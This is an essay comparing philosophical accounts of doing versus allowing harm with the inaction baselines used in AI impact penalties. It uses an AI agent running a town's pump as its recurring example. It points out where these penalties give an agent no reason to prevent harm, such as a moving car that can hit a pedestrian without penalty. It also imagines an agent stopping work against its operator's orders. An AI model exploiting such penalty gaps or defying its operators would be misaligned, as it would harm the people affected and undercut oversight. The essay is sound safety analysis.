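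If moral opinions do affect classification, they may explain much of the disagreement about the four test cases. The doctor saves five lives and the man who phones is keeping his own income, whereas the enemy wants his victim dead and the man on the gallows is innocent. People would then tend to say that the doctor and the caller allow harm and that the agents in the other two cases do it, even if all barrier removals belonged in the same category. This helps Rickless explain away the reaction to the enemy. But it also undermines the evidence that the doctor merely allows harm, which is one of the main reasons for preferring Rickless's view to Quinn's.

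The cases differ in who provides the help as well as in moral approval. The doctor and the caller withdraw help that they themselves were giving or about to give, while the enemy takes away a net that a firefighter provided. McMahan and Woollard think differences of this kind are what matter, and conclude that some barrier removals do harm while others merely allow it.

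## Does it matter who provided the protection and whose it is?

McMahan (1993) argues in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* that removing a barrier to death is killing in some cases and letting die in others. Most people would say that an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and turns off the respirator keeping a man alive kills him, but that a doctor who turns it off with official sanction lets him die. McMahan makes the same comparison between the enemy who takes the net in Burning Building and the firefighter who moves it to save more people.

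### Who provided the barrier

In Woollard's statement of McMahan's rule, removing a barrier merely allows harm if and only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Someone who meets these conditions has not finished helping, and stopping partway is one way of not helping. Once the barrier is working and needs nothing more from its provider, the victim is safe, and taking it away does harm.

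The rule agrees with the common reaction to all four test cases. The enemy did not provide the net, and the person at the lever presumably did not provide the trap door, so both do harm. The doctor in Hospital connected the patient herself, and the respirator needs the hospital's continuing support, so she allows harm. So does the man who phones his accountant, because the money has not yet reached the village. The firefighter's net stands up by itself, so he counts as allowing harm rather than killing only because the man has not yet landed in it.

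McMahan's pairs differ in motive as well as in who provided the barrier, so Rickless distrusts them. Woollard offers a pair in which the motive stays the same. Everyone is a private citizen, and the agent takes away a net that would have caught a falling man because he needs it to save his wife from another burning building. Woollard thinks that if the agent owns the net, he merely allows the man to die and acts permissibly, but if the falling man owns it, the agent does harm and acts wrongly.

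Woollard concedes that people react differently if the owner takes back his own net only because the heat would damage its expensive frame. Many would call that murder, as Kai Draper does in a very similar case. Woollard thinks they are responding to a separate distinction between action and inaction, which also matters morally. But Quinn could take their reaction at face value and say that the owner does harm.

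McMahan also has to explain why it makes no difference whether the first firefighter or a colleague moves the net to save more people. He allows that one agent can act on behalf of another, or that several can act as a team. When a volunteer who is keeping a patient alive asks a doctor to disconnect the two of them, the doctor likewise acts for the volunteer.

This rule works well for colleagues but less well for Rickless's passer-by, who moves the net from one person to five without being asked. If he is not acting for the firefighter, the rule implies that he kills the one, even though he does the same thing as the second firefighter for the same reason. If we say he acts for the firefighter because the firefighter would have approved, the classification depends partly on whether people approve of the removal.

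Suppose an AI agent works the river town's pump for a water company. If the agent stops on the company's instructions, it withdraws the company's aid. If it stops against instructions, it is unclear how the rule applies, because the agent did the pumping but the company owns the pump.

McMahan also does not count a respirator as a self-sustaining barrier, even if it runs for days without anyone touching it. He says it still needs more from the hospital because it uses the hospital's resources and could be helping someone else, so he classifies switching it off as letting die. But this reasoning causes a problem in Gallows if the person who pulls the lever owns the trap door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the trap door then uses the owner's resources, so the rule may imply that the owner merely lets the man hang.

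McMahan has a partial answer. He thinks someone who infects a man with a fatal disease, keeps him alive for a while and then stops has killed him by infecting him, even though stopping is in itself letting die. A hangman who put the noose round the man's neck would likewise be a killer because of what he did earlier. But this doesn't cover an owner who finds the man already standing there and pulls the lever.

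### Whether the rule is morally neutral

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, think that moral opinions influenced McMahan's classifications without his noticing. All three agree that the line between killing and letting die should not depend on which conduct is permissible. Otherwise it would be circular to say that some conduct is wrong because it is a killing. McMahan warns against saying that a mother who starves her baby kills it. He thinks she lets it die, and that people call it killing because she has a duty to feed the baby. Persson and Savulescu argue that he makes the reverse mistake when he classifies the withdrawal of one's own aid as letting die because people are entitled to withdraw it.

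On Persson and Savulescu's account, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision. A mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, because the baby would also have starved if she had been unconscious. But if a volunteer has connected a patient to his own body to keep the patient alive, and then disconnects himself, he causes the death, because the patient would have lived if the volunteer had been unconscious. Persson and Savulescu add that the disease, not the volunteer, kills the patient. They don't conclude that the volunteer acts wrongly. They find it absurd that one may refuse to start giving aid but may never stop, and they reject the claim that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die.

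In 1993 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorised doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. They treated this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu think removing the tube caused his death, whereas failing to replace an empty bag of nutrition would not have. In their view, calling it letting die spared the court from explaining how this decision differed from forms of euthanasia it would have held illegal.

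Several of their cases are meant to show that McMahan's classification is odd in itself. If the owner of an aquarium takes out the fish he has bred, the account implies that he lets them die, as McMahan acknowledges. If a fish from the sea has slipped in among them, the account implies that he kills that one and lets the others die.

Persson and Savulescu also point out that a provider who leaves his aid in place lets the patient live. If withdrawing it counts as letting the patient die, he lets something happen whatever he does. They think this is impossible, since letting something happen means refraining from an intervention that would have prevented it. This objection seems less damaging, because "letting someone live" may mean only not bringing about their death.

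Another example concerns a person's own death. Common morality sees no moral difference between killing oneself and letting oneself die, so no such difference can distort the classification. A man has been feeding the fire that heats his shelter. He walks out into a blizzard and dies of cold. He has abandoned protection that he was providing and would have had to keep providing, but he causes his own death rather than letting it happen. If he had stayed inside and let the fire go out, he would have let himself die.

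The comparison is not quite fair to McMahan, because the man moves into danger as well as leaving his protection behind. The case would be a closer test if he stayed inside and poured water on the fire. Many people would probably still say he caused his own death, so the objection has some force.

### What the victim had without the agent

Two cases from Kamm's *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties* (1994) make it easier to answer the suspicion that "letting die" is just a name for permissible withdrawals. In the first, someone with a duty to save a life starts to help and then stops. Kamm thinks he lets the person die, although he acts wrongly. In the second, someone has a right to end a patient's life support but played no part in providing it. Kamm thinks that if he ends it, he kills the patient, although permissibly. So whether a withdrawal counts as killing or letting die doesn't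 determine whether it is permissible.

Kamm asks instead whether the victim depended on the agent for protection, which she regards as a causal question. On her view, an agent kills if he introduces an original cause of death, for example by stabbing someone, or removes a defence for which the victim did not depend on him. He lets the victim die if he removes a defence he was providing and some other cause then kills the victim. Like McMahan, she counts a hospital's staff as one agent for this purpose.

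She defends this view with her Entitlement Thesis, which holds that, relative to you, I am entitled to what I have independently of you, even if I have it only because other people are helping me. A patient on a hospital's respirator therefore has his life independently of an intruder, but not of the hospital. If the hospital turns off the respirator, he loses only what the hospital was giving him.

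Kamm connects this with a view, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore had criticised, that the baseline for judging whether an agent makes someone worse off differs between agents. She takes the aid provider's baseline to be the victim's condition before the aid began, and the intruder's to be the victim's condition when he arrives, with the aid already in place.

Helping someone doesn't give the helper unlimited power over him. Suppose a hospital switches off a patient's respirator at noon, and he could live without it until six. If the hospital poisons him at three, it takes from him three hours of life that the respirator was not providing. For those hours, the hospital is in the same position as an intruder who did the same.

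In other work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm names two properties of every case of letting die. The victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and saving him would mean interfering with the agent. She illustrates the second property with a driver. If he swerves into a tree to avoid running over a pedestrian, he avoids imposing on the pedestrian first, whereas if he has to swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian from something else, he is the one imposed on first, for the pedestrian's sake.

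Some killings share both properties, and Kamm thinks these are morally equivalent to letting die. If unplugging a patient stops his heart directly, the hospital has introduced a new cause of death and so has killed him. But he loses only what the machine was giving him, so this killing is morally almost the same as letting him die. She thinks it may even be permissible to give a lethal injection, which is clearly a killing, to a patient whom the agent is keeping alive.

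Persson and Savulescu use a similar case to argue against the doctrine. A machine gives a dying patient a drug, and his body adapts to it so that stopping it would kill him by a kind of shock. The doctors then discover that he will soon fall into a final coma anyway. If they stop the drug, he will die of shock at the moment he would otherwise have lost consciousness. Stopping it would be killing him, but Persson and Savulescu find it unreasonable to forbid this when he loses no conscious life.

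Kamm agrees that such killings can be acceptable. She keeps a version of the doctrine by saying that killing is usually worse than letting die because it usually takes away what the victim had independently of the killer. Her defence depends less than McMahan's on which acts count as killing. Even if Persson and Savulescu are right that ending one's own aid always causes death, Kamm can still say that it needs no more justification than letting die.

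This also applies to aid that someone has a duty to give. In another of Kamm's examples, a bodyguard with a duty to save her drowning employer fails to make the necessary effort. Kamm thinks this is less bad than failing to make the same effort to avoid drowning a stranger. If the bodyguard is already holding her employer out of the water and does something that makes the employer fall back in, that is morally closer to never having helped than to drowning someone who was safe without her. But Kamm thinks that breaking a promise of help comes closer to killing if the promise led someone to take a risk.

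Kamm's view treats the river town's hand pump and a pump that runs by itself alike, which avoids the odd difference Quinn's account makes between them. In both cases the town loses only what the agent was providing, so the agent allows the flood even if it has to press a switch to stop the pump. But if the town sold its own pump when the agent took over, it was safe before the agent's aid began, and it loses more than the agent gave it when the agent stops. Kamm does not discuss helpers who displace other protection, but her baseline suggests that this would bring the agent closer to doing harm.

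The same reasoning could give her a better answer to Gallows than McMahan's. Before the man climbed the scaffold, he didn't need anyone's trap door to keep him alive. Measured from that condition, the owner who pulls the lever takes away much more than the support of the trap door.

### Whose barrier it is

Woollard (2013) argues in *If This Is My Body* that whether removing a barrier does harm or merely allows it depends on who the barrier belongs to. Suppose that the man in Impoverished Village keeps money in an account that pays its interest to the village each month, and the villagers have fed themselves on it for over a year. The aid is already working and continues without him, so on a plain reading of McMahan's conditions he does harm if he withdraws the money. Woollard thinks he merely allows harm as long as the money is his, although he may have to give the villagers notice. She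 also points out that in the original case the accountant arranged everything, so the man provides the aid only in the sense that the money is his. McMahan had partly moved towards this view by counting a machine as needing more from the hospital whenever it uses the hospital's resources.

Woollard develops Foot's idea that harm results from a sequence of events. When Bob pushes a boulder downhill and it kills Victor, the boulder's rolling is part of the sequence, while the lack of a wall at the bottom is only a background condition. On Woollard's account, an agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and allows it if every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition.

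Woollard calls a fact "substantial" if it is by nature suited to being part of a sequence. Positive facts, that something is the case, are substantial. Negative facts, such as the absence of a barrier, are non-substantial and normally only conditions. She takes some support from Bennett's idea that positive facts are more informative. Saying that a car is parked across the road narrows down its location much more than saying that it isn't there, which leaves almost every other location possible, and Victor dies whichever of those the car is in.

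Bob acts when he drives his own car out of the boulder's path, but his driving matters to Victor's death only because it leads to the car's absence. Woollard tests this by supposing the boulder was too big for the car to stop. Neither the car's absence nor the driving would then be relevant to Victor's death. She reasons that behaviour which contributes to a harm only through a background condition must itself be a background condition, so Bob merely allows the death.

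If the car is Victor's, however, Victor has lost protection that he had provided for himself. In Woollard's terms, the car's absence is now substantial relative to his death, and Bob does harm by driving it away. The absence is still a mere condition of other things, such as the growth of plants that the car would have shaded. Likewise, someone who removes a man's parachute before he jumps does harm, even though this only takes away a barrier.

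Woollard explains this effect of ownership with the idea of imposition. An agent causally imposes on someone if a chain of substantial facts runs from his behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to that person. A potential victim normatively imposes on an agent if morality requires the agent to use his body or resources for the victim's sake. Woollard argues that for something to be mine, I need some protection against both. Others must not be free to damage or take it whenever they have a use for it, and I must not be required to give it up whenever it would do more good elsewhere. A rule that makes doing harm hard to justify and allowing harm easier to justify gives me both protections.

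This is also her answer to Howard-Snyder's complaint that Quinn could have drawn the line anywhere. Authority over my own things is a power to keep others out. If I get soaked in the rain while you stand beside me with a spare umbrella, you have not interfered with my body. If my authority over my body covered that case, it would extend to your umbrella.

These protections have limits. Woollard thinks that someone must use his car to take a heart attack victim to hospital even if this seriously damages the car. So she could condemn the man who takes back his net to save its frame, without classifying what he does as doing harm.

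### Barriers that belong to someone else or to no one

In her notes, Woollard extends the account to barriers that belong to neither the agent nor the victim. A natural barrier that nobody has claimed counts as the victim's if he is obviously using it. A third party's barrier counts as the victim's if the third party means him to use it. Otherwise it counts as the agent's, and removing it merely allows harm.

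None of the three philosophers discusses the wall in the river town, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their accounts. They treat the agent as a person who can own things and provide aid, which may not be true of an AI system.

| Whose wall the agent takes | McMahan | Kamm | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, which it put up for the town | allowing | allowing | allowing |
| The town's | doing | doing | doing |
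| A neighbouring town's, lent to this one | doing | doing | doing |
| A stranger's, which protects the town by accident | doing | doing | allowing |
| Nobody's: a bank of stones that the town knowingly uses | doing | doing | doing |
| Nobody's: a bank of stones that no one has noticed | doing | doing | allowing |

The accounts disagree only about protection that the town has by luck. McMahan and Kamm count removing it as doing harm because the agent did not provide it, whereas Woollard counts removing it as allowing harm because the town has no claim to it. Her view has the awkward consequence that an agent who took away the unnoticed stones, knowing that a flood was coming, would merely be allowing the town to drown.

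In Barry and colleagues' experiment, most people who had to choose between doing and allowing harm said that John, who knowingly removed the rock, did the harm. Woollard's account implies that he merely allowed it if the rock belonged to nobody and Tom wasn't using it. Woollard could again appeal to the separate importance of action and inaction, but the more often she has to do so, the less of ordinary moral judgement her distinction between doing and allowing explains.

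Woollard amended the account in response to Schaffer's point about guns. When Bob shoots Victor, he releases the catch that held back the gun's spring. The catch belongs to Bob, so he seems merely to remove his own barrier. Woollard replies that the catch is also part of the threat, since the gun needs the pressure that builds up in the spring behind it. She therefore adds that an agent does harm by removing his own barrier if the barrier is part of the sequence leading to the harm.

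The amendment could also deal with an owner who pulls the lever on his own gallows, since the trap door is part of the machinery that kills. It suggests a way to distinguish two flood gates. A gate that has held back a reservoir for years has helped to create the weight of water behind it, so its owner does harm by opening it. If the owner had instead closed a gate to protect the town from a natural flood that would otherwise have reached it, he merely withdraws his protection by opening it. Barry and Øverland's account also separates stored water from water on its way, but Woollard's gives a reason for the distinction, that people are responsible for threats their own belongings pose.

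Persson and Savulescu accuse McMahan of making the classification depend on moral facts, and Woollard accepts that it does. She thinks this is appropriate because the distinction is fundamentally about whether someone has intruded on another, which depends on what belongs to whom. For her, belonging is a moral relationship that can be weaker than legal ownership. A rented car, for example, belongs to the renter during the rental. Belonging also does not settle what a person is permitted to do, since the heart attack case shows that people may have to give up the use of what is theirs.

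The reasoning is therefore less circular than Persson and Savulescu suggest, but classifying a removal can't settle who owns the protection. If the agent and the town both claim the wall, they will also disagree about whether taking it does harm.

### When the barrier is a person's body

Kingma and Woollard (2024), in *Can You Do Harm to Your Fetus?*, apply this way of thinking to pregnancy. They object to what they call the justificatory bypass, in which people learn that drinking or smoking in pregnancy can damage a fetus and immediately condemn the woman. These people treat the rule against doing harm as if it settled the matter, without asking what she owes the fetus. Kingma and Woollard think pregnant women do have special obligations, at least while they intend to continue the pregnancy, but that those who condemn them have to argue from those obligations.

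A pregnant woman's body protects and nourishes the fetus, so in some respects it acts as a barrier. Smoking may make that barrier less effective, and taking in something toxic contaminates it. Kingma and Woollard argue that contaminating a barrier differs morally from a standard case of doing harm, because it affects the victim only through the victim's use of the barrier. If she weren't pregnant, she could do the same thing to her own body without harming anyone else.

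In *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, a reply published in August 2026, Reed and Hershenov concede that harming someone who depends on the agent for safety isn't like pushing a boulder at someone who was safe without the agent. But they think it may still be a wrongful, though less serious, doing of harm. They borrow from Kamm the idea that killing someone whom one is keeping alive shares some of the moral character of letting die. They also doubt that the justificatory bypass is common, since people already judge pregnant women more leniently than others who cause comparable harm.

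Kingma and Woollard's evidence for this is indirect. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured a fine, therapy or education, or no punishment for women who have illegal abortions, and they hypothesise that people would be far less lenient about infanticide. But this evidence concerns abortion, and they are writing mainly about drinking, smoking and diet.

A discussion published with the reply contains more direct challenges. Hershenov imagines a poisoner who has built up a tolerance to arsenic and then gives her anaemic enemy a blood transfusion. She is surely doing harm, even though she does it through the same body that supports his life. A commenter, Kurt B., raises the case of thalidomide, a drug that women took for morning sickness and that can cause birth defects after a single dose of 50 milligrams. The thalidomide case is the better test, because the poisoner's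 malice may affect people's reaction to her, whereas a woman taking thalidomide wants only to stop feeling sick.

Woollard's earlier account seems to support the critics here. When Bob drives off in his own car, the chain from his behaviour to Victor's death passes through an absence, whereas every link is positive when a drug passes from a woman's blood to the fetus. By the same reasoning, an agent in the river town that supplied drinking water from its own reservoir might only allow harm if it shut off the supply, but it would do harm if it polluted the water.

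Kingma and Woollard can still say the case is unusual, because a rule against contamination limits what a woman may do with her own body in a way that a rule against pushing boulders does not. That would be a reason to treat her more leniently, as Reed and Hershenov already do, but not to deny that she does harm.

Hershenov also thinks that Kingma and Woollard rely too much on special obligations. In his view, a woman who chose to have sex or IVF is partly responsible for the fetus's need. He adds that an IVF embryo could have stayed frozen or gone to another woman's womb, so ending the pregnancy may leave it worse off than if she had never supported it. This resembles the case of the town that sold its own pump, and would weaken the claim that the victim loses only what the agent was giving.

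In the same discussion, Stephen Kershnar asks whether Kingma and Woollard's argument is circular. They allow that a woman's special duties might turn her conduct into a standard case of doing harm. The argument would be circular if her duty not to harm the fetus depended on whether she would be doing harm, and that in turn depended on her duties. Kingma and Woollard could avoid this by basing the special duties on something else, such as her decision to continue the pregnancy.

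## What rule for doing and allowing do inaction baselines follow?

Foot, Quinn, McMahan and Woollard all examine how an agent's conduct connects to a harm. Counterfactual accounts instead compare the actual world with one without the agent's contribution. On these accounts, the agent did the harm if it occurs only in the actual world, and merely allowed it if it occurs in both. An inaction baseline makes the same comparison, so objections to these accounts may also apply to penalties that use it. Neither the philosophers nor the engineers draw this parallel, and the matching below is an inference from their definitions.

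### If the agent had never existed

The simplest counterfactual test is whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had never existed. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water fails this test because the swimmer would otherwise have lived, while someone who only watches a stranger drown passes. The never-deployed baseline is the same test applied to an AI agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Shelly Kagan. A king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The new king refuses, and the younger brother starves. Had the elder brother never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. The test therefore implies that the new king did the harm, but he plainly only let his brother die.

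The never-deployed baseline has the same fault. Suppose the river town bought its AI agent with money it would otherwise have spent on repairing a bridge, and the bridge later collapses. In the never-deployed world the bridge still stands, so the penalty counts the collapse against the agent, even though the agent may have done nothing to the bridge.

Kamm makes a related objection to Leo Katz's version of the test. Someone is about to save a life when a trendsetter arrives and refuses to help. Because of this, the rescuer decides not to help either, and the victim dies. The victim would have lived if the trendsetter had never existed, but Kamm denies that the trendsetter killed anyone.

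Asking what would have happened if the agent had been absent doesn't help much to distinguish doing from allowing. In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett imagines a car rolling towards a cliff while a bystander, who could stop it with a rock, does nothing. Suppose a fool set the car rolling only because he saw the bystander there. If the bystander had been absent, the car would have been safe, yet he only allowed its destruction. Bennett instead imagines the bystander present but not exercising his agency.

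Krakovna and colleagues make much the same change when they define inaction as a series of no-ops instead of never being deployed. This change handles the bridge case, because an idle agent would still have cost the town its repair money. It also handles the trendsetter case if the rescuer would have copied an idle newcomer too.

The change does not help with harms that someone else would have caused anyway, which were also a problem for Bennett's account. In Howard-Snyder's example, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. Had he stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. A counterfactual test implies that Franz merely allowed the death. All the inaction baselines share this problem. If each of two AI agents would open the flood gate whenever the other did not, neither incurs a penalty for the flood.

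### If the agent had done nothing

Alan Donagan proposed in 1977 that an agent allows whatever would have happened if she had not intervened in the course of nature. Bennett distinguishes three ways a person's agency can relate to an event. A woman's head may move because a brick hits it, because she nods, or because she feels a sneeze coming and decides not to suppress it. In the third case she exercises her agency, but her head moves as it would have if she had not. On Bennett's restatement of Donagan's test, a person allows an outcome if she could have prevented it and it would have occurred even if she had not exercised her agency at all.

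Bennett changed whose agency the test sets aside. For Donagan, if you start a fire and I could have stopped you, I do not allow the fire to start, because it came about through someone else's agency. Bennett thinks this conflates two questions, and he sets aside only the agency of the person under discussion. Inaction baselines do the same. Engineers, diners and saboteurs still act in the baseline, so a flood that a saboteur causes is part of what would have happened anyway.

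The test also concerns a particular outcome, whether or not the person was idle. Bennett's bystander may be making a daisy chain while the car goes over the cliff, but he still allows the crash rather than making it happen. Similarly, an agent that paints the town hall while the river rises may incur a penalty for the paint but not for the flood.

It is unclear what abstaining means for a person. Perhaps we should imagine the person asleep or in a trance. The no-op gives the test a more definite meaning for machines, because the designers only have to work out what would follow if the agent were off for one time step.

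Bennett's objections to Donagan's test involve muscle spasms. In one, a man feels a spasm starting that will make his body push a parked car down a slope. He could suppress it but chooses not to. On the test, he merely allows the car to roll, and Bennett suspects that few people would be comfortable with that description. In another, Henry's hand is about to jerk onto a button that sounds an alarm, and he holds it back. The test implies that he keeps the alarm silent, but he seems only to refrain from setting it off.

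Many machines keep moving when nobody controls them. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a self-driving car that is rewarded for reaching the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps a constant speed by default. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way, so a no-op there would kill him. Under the stepwise baseline, the car incurs no penalty for driving on and would probably incur one for stopping.

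The car differs from the man with the spasm because it gained its speed through its own earlier action. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, since doing nothing after that would kill him. But it receives this penalty whether or not it later brakes, so it gains nothing by braking. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the car never set off, so it gives the agent a reason to stop. However, if the designers switch the agent on when the car is already moving, the pedestrian also dies in that baseline, and the agent can run him over without penalty.

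Philosophers have discussed similar cases as a problem about letting oneself do harm. In Hanna's example, Agent put lethal poison in a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. Hanna thinks Agent must warn him even if she could save five other people from drowning instead, although she should save the five if she were choosing between ordinary cases of allowing harm. Hanna also thinks Agent may not drive over an unconscious person who is blocking the road to the teapot, even if five people are about to drink from it. Yet someone who must harm either one person or five should harm the one. Hanna concludes that failing to warn is equivalent neither to doing harm nor to merely allowing it.

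Neither baseline gives this intermediate result. The stepwise baseline treats the poisoner's silence as though someone else had poisoned the tea, although with rollouts it penalizes the earlier poisoning separately. The initial inaction baseline counts the death against her in full. Persson describes a similar choice between giving special importance to what one does now or to the difference between one's own agency and everything else, and finds both options unsatisfactory.

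### What a zero penalty means

If you stand by while a person drowns, the death is a consequence of how you used your agency, even if the person would also have drowned had you never existed. Had you not existed, your agency would have played no part in the death, and you would not be responsible. Because everything else is the same in the two cases, it can look as though you are not responsible when you stand by either, so counterfactual accounts may seem to explain why allowing harm is less serious than doing it. Bennett thinks only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I didn't" seem like having had nothing to do with it.

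In the comments on the post about the self-driving car, one reader asked whether impact measures distinguish between killing someone by doing nothing and not killing someone by doing nothing. Vika replied that impact measures do not consider such judgements. She compared the do-nothing baseline to the agent never being deployed, and said that if someone dies in the meantime, the death is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact.

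This is right about an agent that nobody deployed. Bennett objects that the same conclusion about responsibility does not follow for an agent that was there and could have helped. His objection does not refute Vika's more modest claim that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and serves to filter out effects the agent did not cause. On that reading, a zero penalty shows that the agent did not change the outcome, but the agent may still have had reason to change it.

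Bennett said that his own distinction obviously lacks moral significance. He made a weaker claim about Donagan's distinction, saying that he could find no reason to accept its significance and that people who do accept it need to argue for it. Designers who want an inaction baseline to track a moral distinction would likewise need to argue that the distinction is morally significant.

### Does non-intervention settle the baseline?

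Kamm has defended non-intervention as the correct baseline for distinguishing doing from allowing. She was responding to an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, and the second as giving a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same outcomes in terms of how many would die, 78% chose the gamble. The wording seems to have shifted the baseline from everyone dying to everyone living.

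Tamara Horowitz concluded that what people call doing harm is just a loss from some reference point, and what they call allowing harm is the absence of a gain. Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, suggests instead that different wordings of the same choice lead people to classify the same deaths differently. If the wording implies that everyone would otherwise die, choosing the programme that saves 200 looks like doing good while allowing 400 deaths, but if it implies that everyone would otherwise live, the same choice looks like causing 400 deaths.

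Kamm replies that careful thought can overcome such effects. The correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Without intervention the disease kills 600 people, so either programme only allows the deaths that remain.

Colombo doubts that this proves the distinction immune to framing. She argues that Kamm can choose the correct description only because Kamm already understands doing harm as imposing on someone's body or possessions. Someone trying to work out the distinction from people's reactions to cases cannot use an account of it to discard reactions that don't fit it. Colombo does not reject the distinction, since she thinks people's reactions are reliable in clear cases. Colombo (2024) later notes that equivalent actions can count as doings or allowings depending on how someone frames morally irrelevant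 features.

Her objection has less force against engineers, who can stipulate a baseline without deriving it from anyone's reactions. But the phrase "if the agent did not intervene" does not specify when the inaction begins. Suppose a doctor has connected a patient to a respirator. The stepwise baseline assumes that she does nothing now, so the machine keeps running, whereas the initial inaction baseline assumes that she never intervened, so nobody would have connected the patient.

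Kamm goes back to before the aid began when the agent is the provider, but not when it is an intruder. The initial inaction baseline gives both results without a special rule, as long as the agent began its aid after the start. There would have been no aid if the provider had done nothing since the start, while someone else's aid would still be in place if the intruder had done nothing.

*Allowing and the Failure to Act* (2024) defends Donagan's claim that every allowing is fundamentally a failure to act, against Foot's objection that someone can allow harm by removing a respirator. It argues that part of the difficulty disappears once we understand an independent sequence of events in relation to the agent's own actions. This view is closer to the initial inaction baseline than to the stepwise one, which treats the results of the agent's past actions as given.

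### The rule that follows from the definitions

Under a stepwise baseline, a no-op gets zero penalty whatever happens next, because it matches the baseline and so do its rollouts. The agent can be penalized for an outcome only at a step when it acts, and only if the outcome would not have followed from doing nothing at that step. This is Donagan's test, as Bennett restates it, applied one step at a time.

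Because doing nothing never incurs a penalty, the agent has some reason to be passive. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing has a similar consequence for people. Almost anything we do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, it seems we should be as passive as possible. Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when it raises someone's risk in advance. An agent with an impact penalty avoids paralysis more simply, because it also earns reward for its task.

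Under the initial inaction baseline, an outcome counts against the agent only if it would not have occurred had the agent never acted. The agent can therefore be penalized for doing nothing if that leaves in place a difference it made earlier, and it can act without penalty if the act returns the world to the state it would have been in anyway.

A little notation shows how the two are related. Let W₀ be how well things go if the agent never acts, and let Wₖ be how well they go if it behaves as it actually did for k steps and takes only no-ops after that. In a world without chance, and ignoring discounting, the stepwise baseline with rollouts compares each Wₖ with Wₖ₋₁, while the initial inaction baseline in effect compares the final outcome, W_T, with W₀. The stepwise losses add up as follows:

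(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W_T₋₁ − W_T) = W₀ − W_T

The initial and stepwise inaction baselines can give different totals under the truncated rule because it ignores gains. If gains could cancel losses, the totals would be the same. Suppose the agent builds a wall that protects a town from flooding, then removes it, leaving the town as exposed as before. The initial inaction baseline gives no penalty for the flood that follows, because the net change is zero. The stepwise baseline gives no credit for building the wall but counts removing it as a loss.

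Whether ending a protection counts as doing or allowing therefore depends either on whether the protection would exist if the agent had never acted or on whether ending it takes an act. The table gives the four combinations under the truncated rule. "Doing" means that the flood counts against the agent under the baseline when the protection ends, and "allowing" means that it does not.

| Would the protection exist if the agent had never acted? | Does ending it take an act? | Example | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
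|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The agent opens a gate that engineers closed. | doing | doing |
| yes | no | The agent dismantles the town's automatic pump, works a hand pump in its place, then stops. | allowing | doing |
| no | yes | The agent takes away a wall that it put up. | doing | allowing |
| no | no | The agent stops working a hand pump that nobody else would have worked. | allowing | allowing |

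The stepwise inaction baseline's verdicts depend only on whether ending the protection takes an act, so they come close to Quinn's, which class harm by whether it results most directly from an action. The initial inaction baseline's verdicts depend only on whether the protection would exist without the agent, which is close to Kamm's question of whether the victim depended on the agent for it. Neither baseline's verdicts depend on who owns the protection.

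The stepwise baseline does not penalize the agent for stopping pumping, but with rollouts it does penalize the agent for dismantling the automatic pump, because doing nothing after that would flood the town. As with the self-driving car, the penalty comes early, and the agent cannot undo it by continuing to pump. A designer who looked only at the total penalty would think the baseline had treated the harm correctly, but the agent would have no reason to keep protecting the town.

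The initial inaction baseline's verdicts also depend on the starting time designers choose for the comparison. If the agent puts up the wall on Monday and they restart the comparison on Tuesday, the wall is part of the baseline from then on, and removing it counts as doing harm. The verdict on the man who phones his accountant to protect his income also depends on the starting time. If the comparison starts on the morning of the call, the village would have received the money had he done nothing, so he does harm. If it starts before he gave the accountant power of attorney, the village would have received nothing, so he merely allows harm. The stepwise baseline classes the call as doing harm in either case, which groups him with a man who, in one of Bennett's examples, deprives the village of the same sum by suing it.

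### A service that the agent inherits

So far, "without the agent" has meant that the agent is present but idle. The difference between this and the never-deployed baseline matters when the agent takes over an existing service. Suppose a woman worked the town's hand pump for years until the water company replaced her with the agent, and one day the agent stops.

Under the stepwise baseline, a no-op incurs no penalty. The initial inaction baseline gives the same result, because if the agent had been idle since its first day, nobody would have been at the pump and the town would have flooded anyway. But if the company had never deployed the agent, the woman would still be pumping, so the never-deployed baseline penalizes the agent for the flood.

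The initial inaction verdict depends on a prediction about what other people would have done. If the company would have noticed an idle agent within the hour and called the woman back, the town would have stayed dry in that baseline too, and the flood would count against the agent. On the same prediction, an agent that worked for a year and stopped after the woman had moved away would be responsible for the town's dependence on it, which would not have arisen if the agent had been idle from the start.

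Kamm treats hospital staff as a single agent, which suggests a distinction between an agent that stops pumping on the company's orders and one that stops against them. By her reasoning, the first merely allows the flood. The never-deployed baseline gives the same result if the company would have given the woman the same order, since the town would then have flooded without the agent too. If the agent stops against orders that the woman would have obeyed, the flood is the agent's doing under this baseline. The two no-op baselines cannot make this distinction unless they include a prediction that the company would have replaced an idle agent.

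The never-deployed baseline gives the right verdict in this case and the wrong one about the bridge for the same reason. The town gave up both the woman's work and the bridge repairs to have the agent, and the comparison counts both losses alike. To keep only the right verdict, a designer would have to limit the comparison to the job that the agent took over and hold everything else as it is now.

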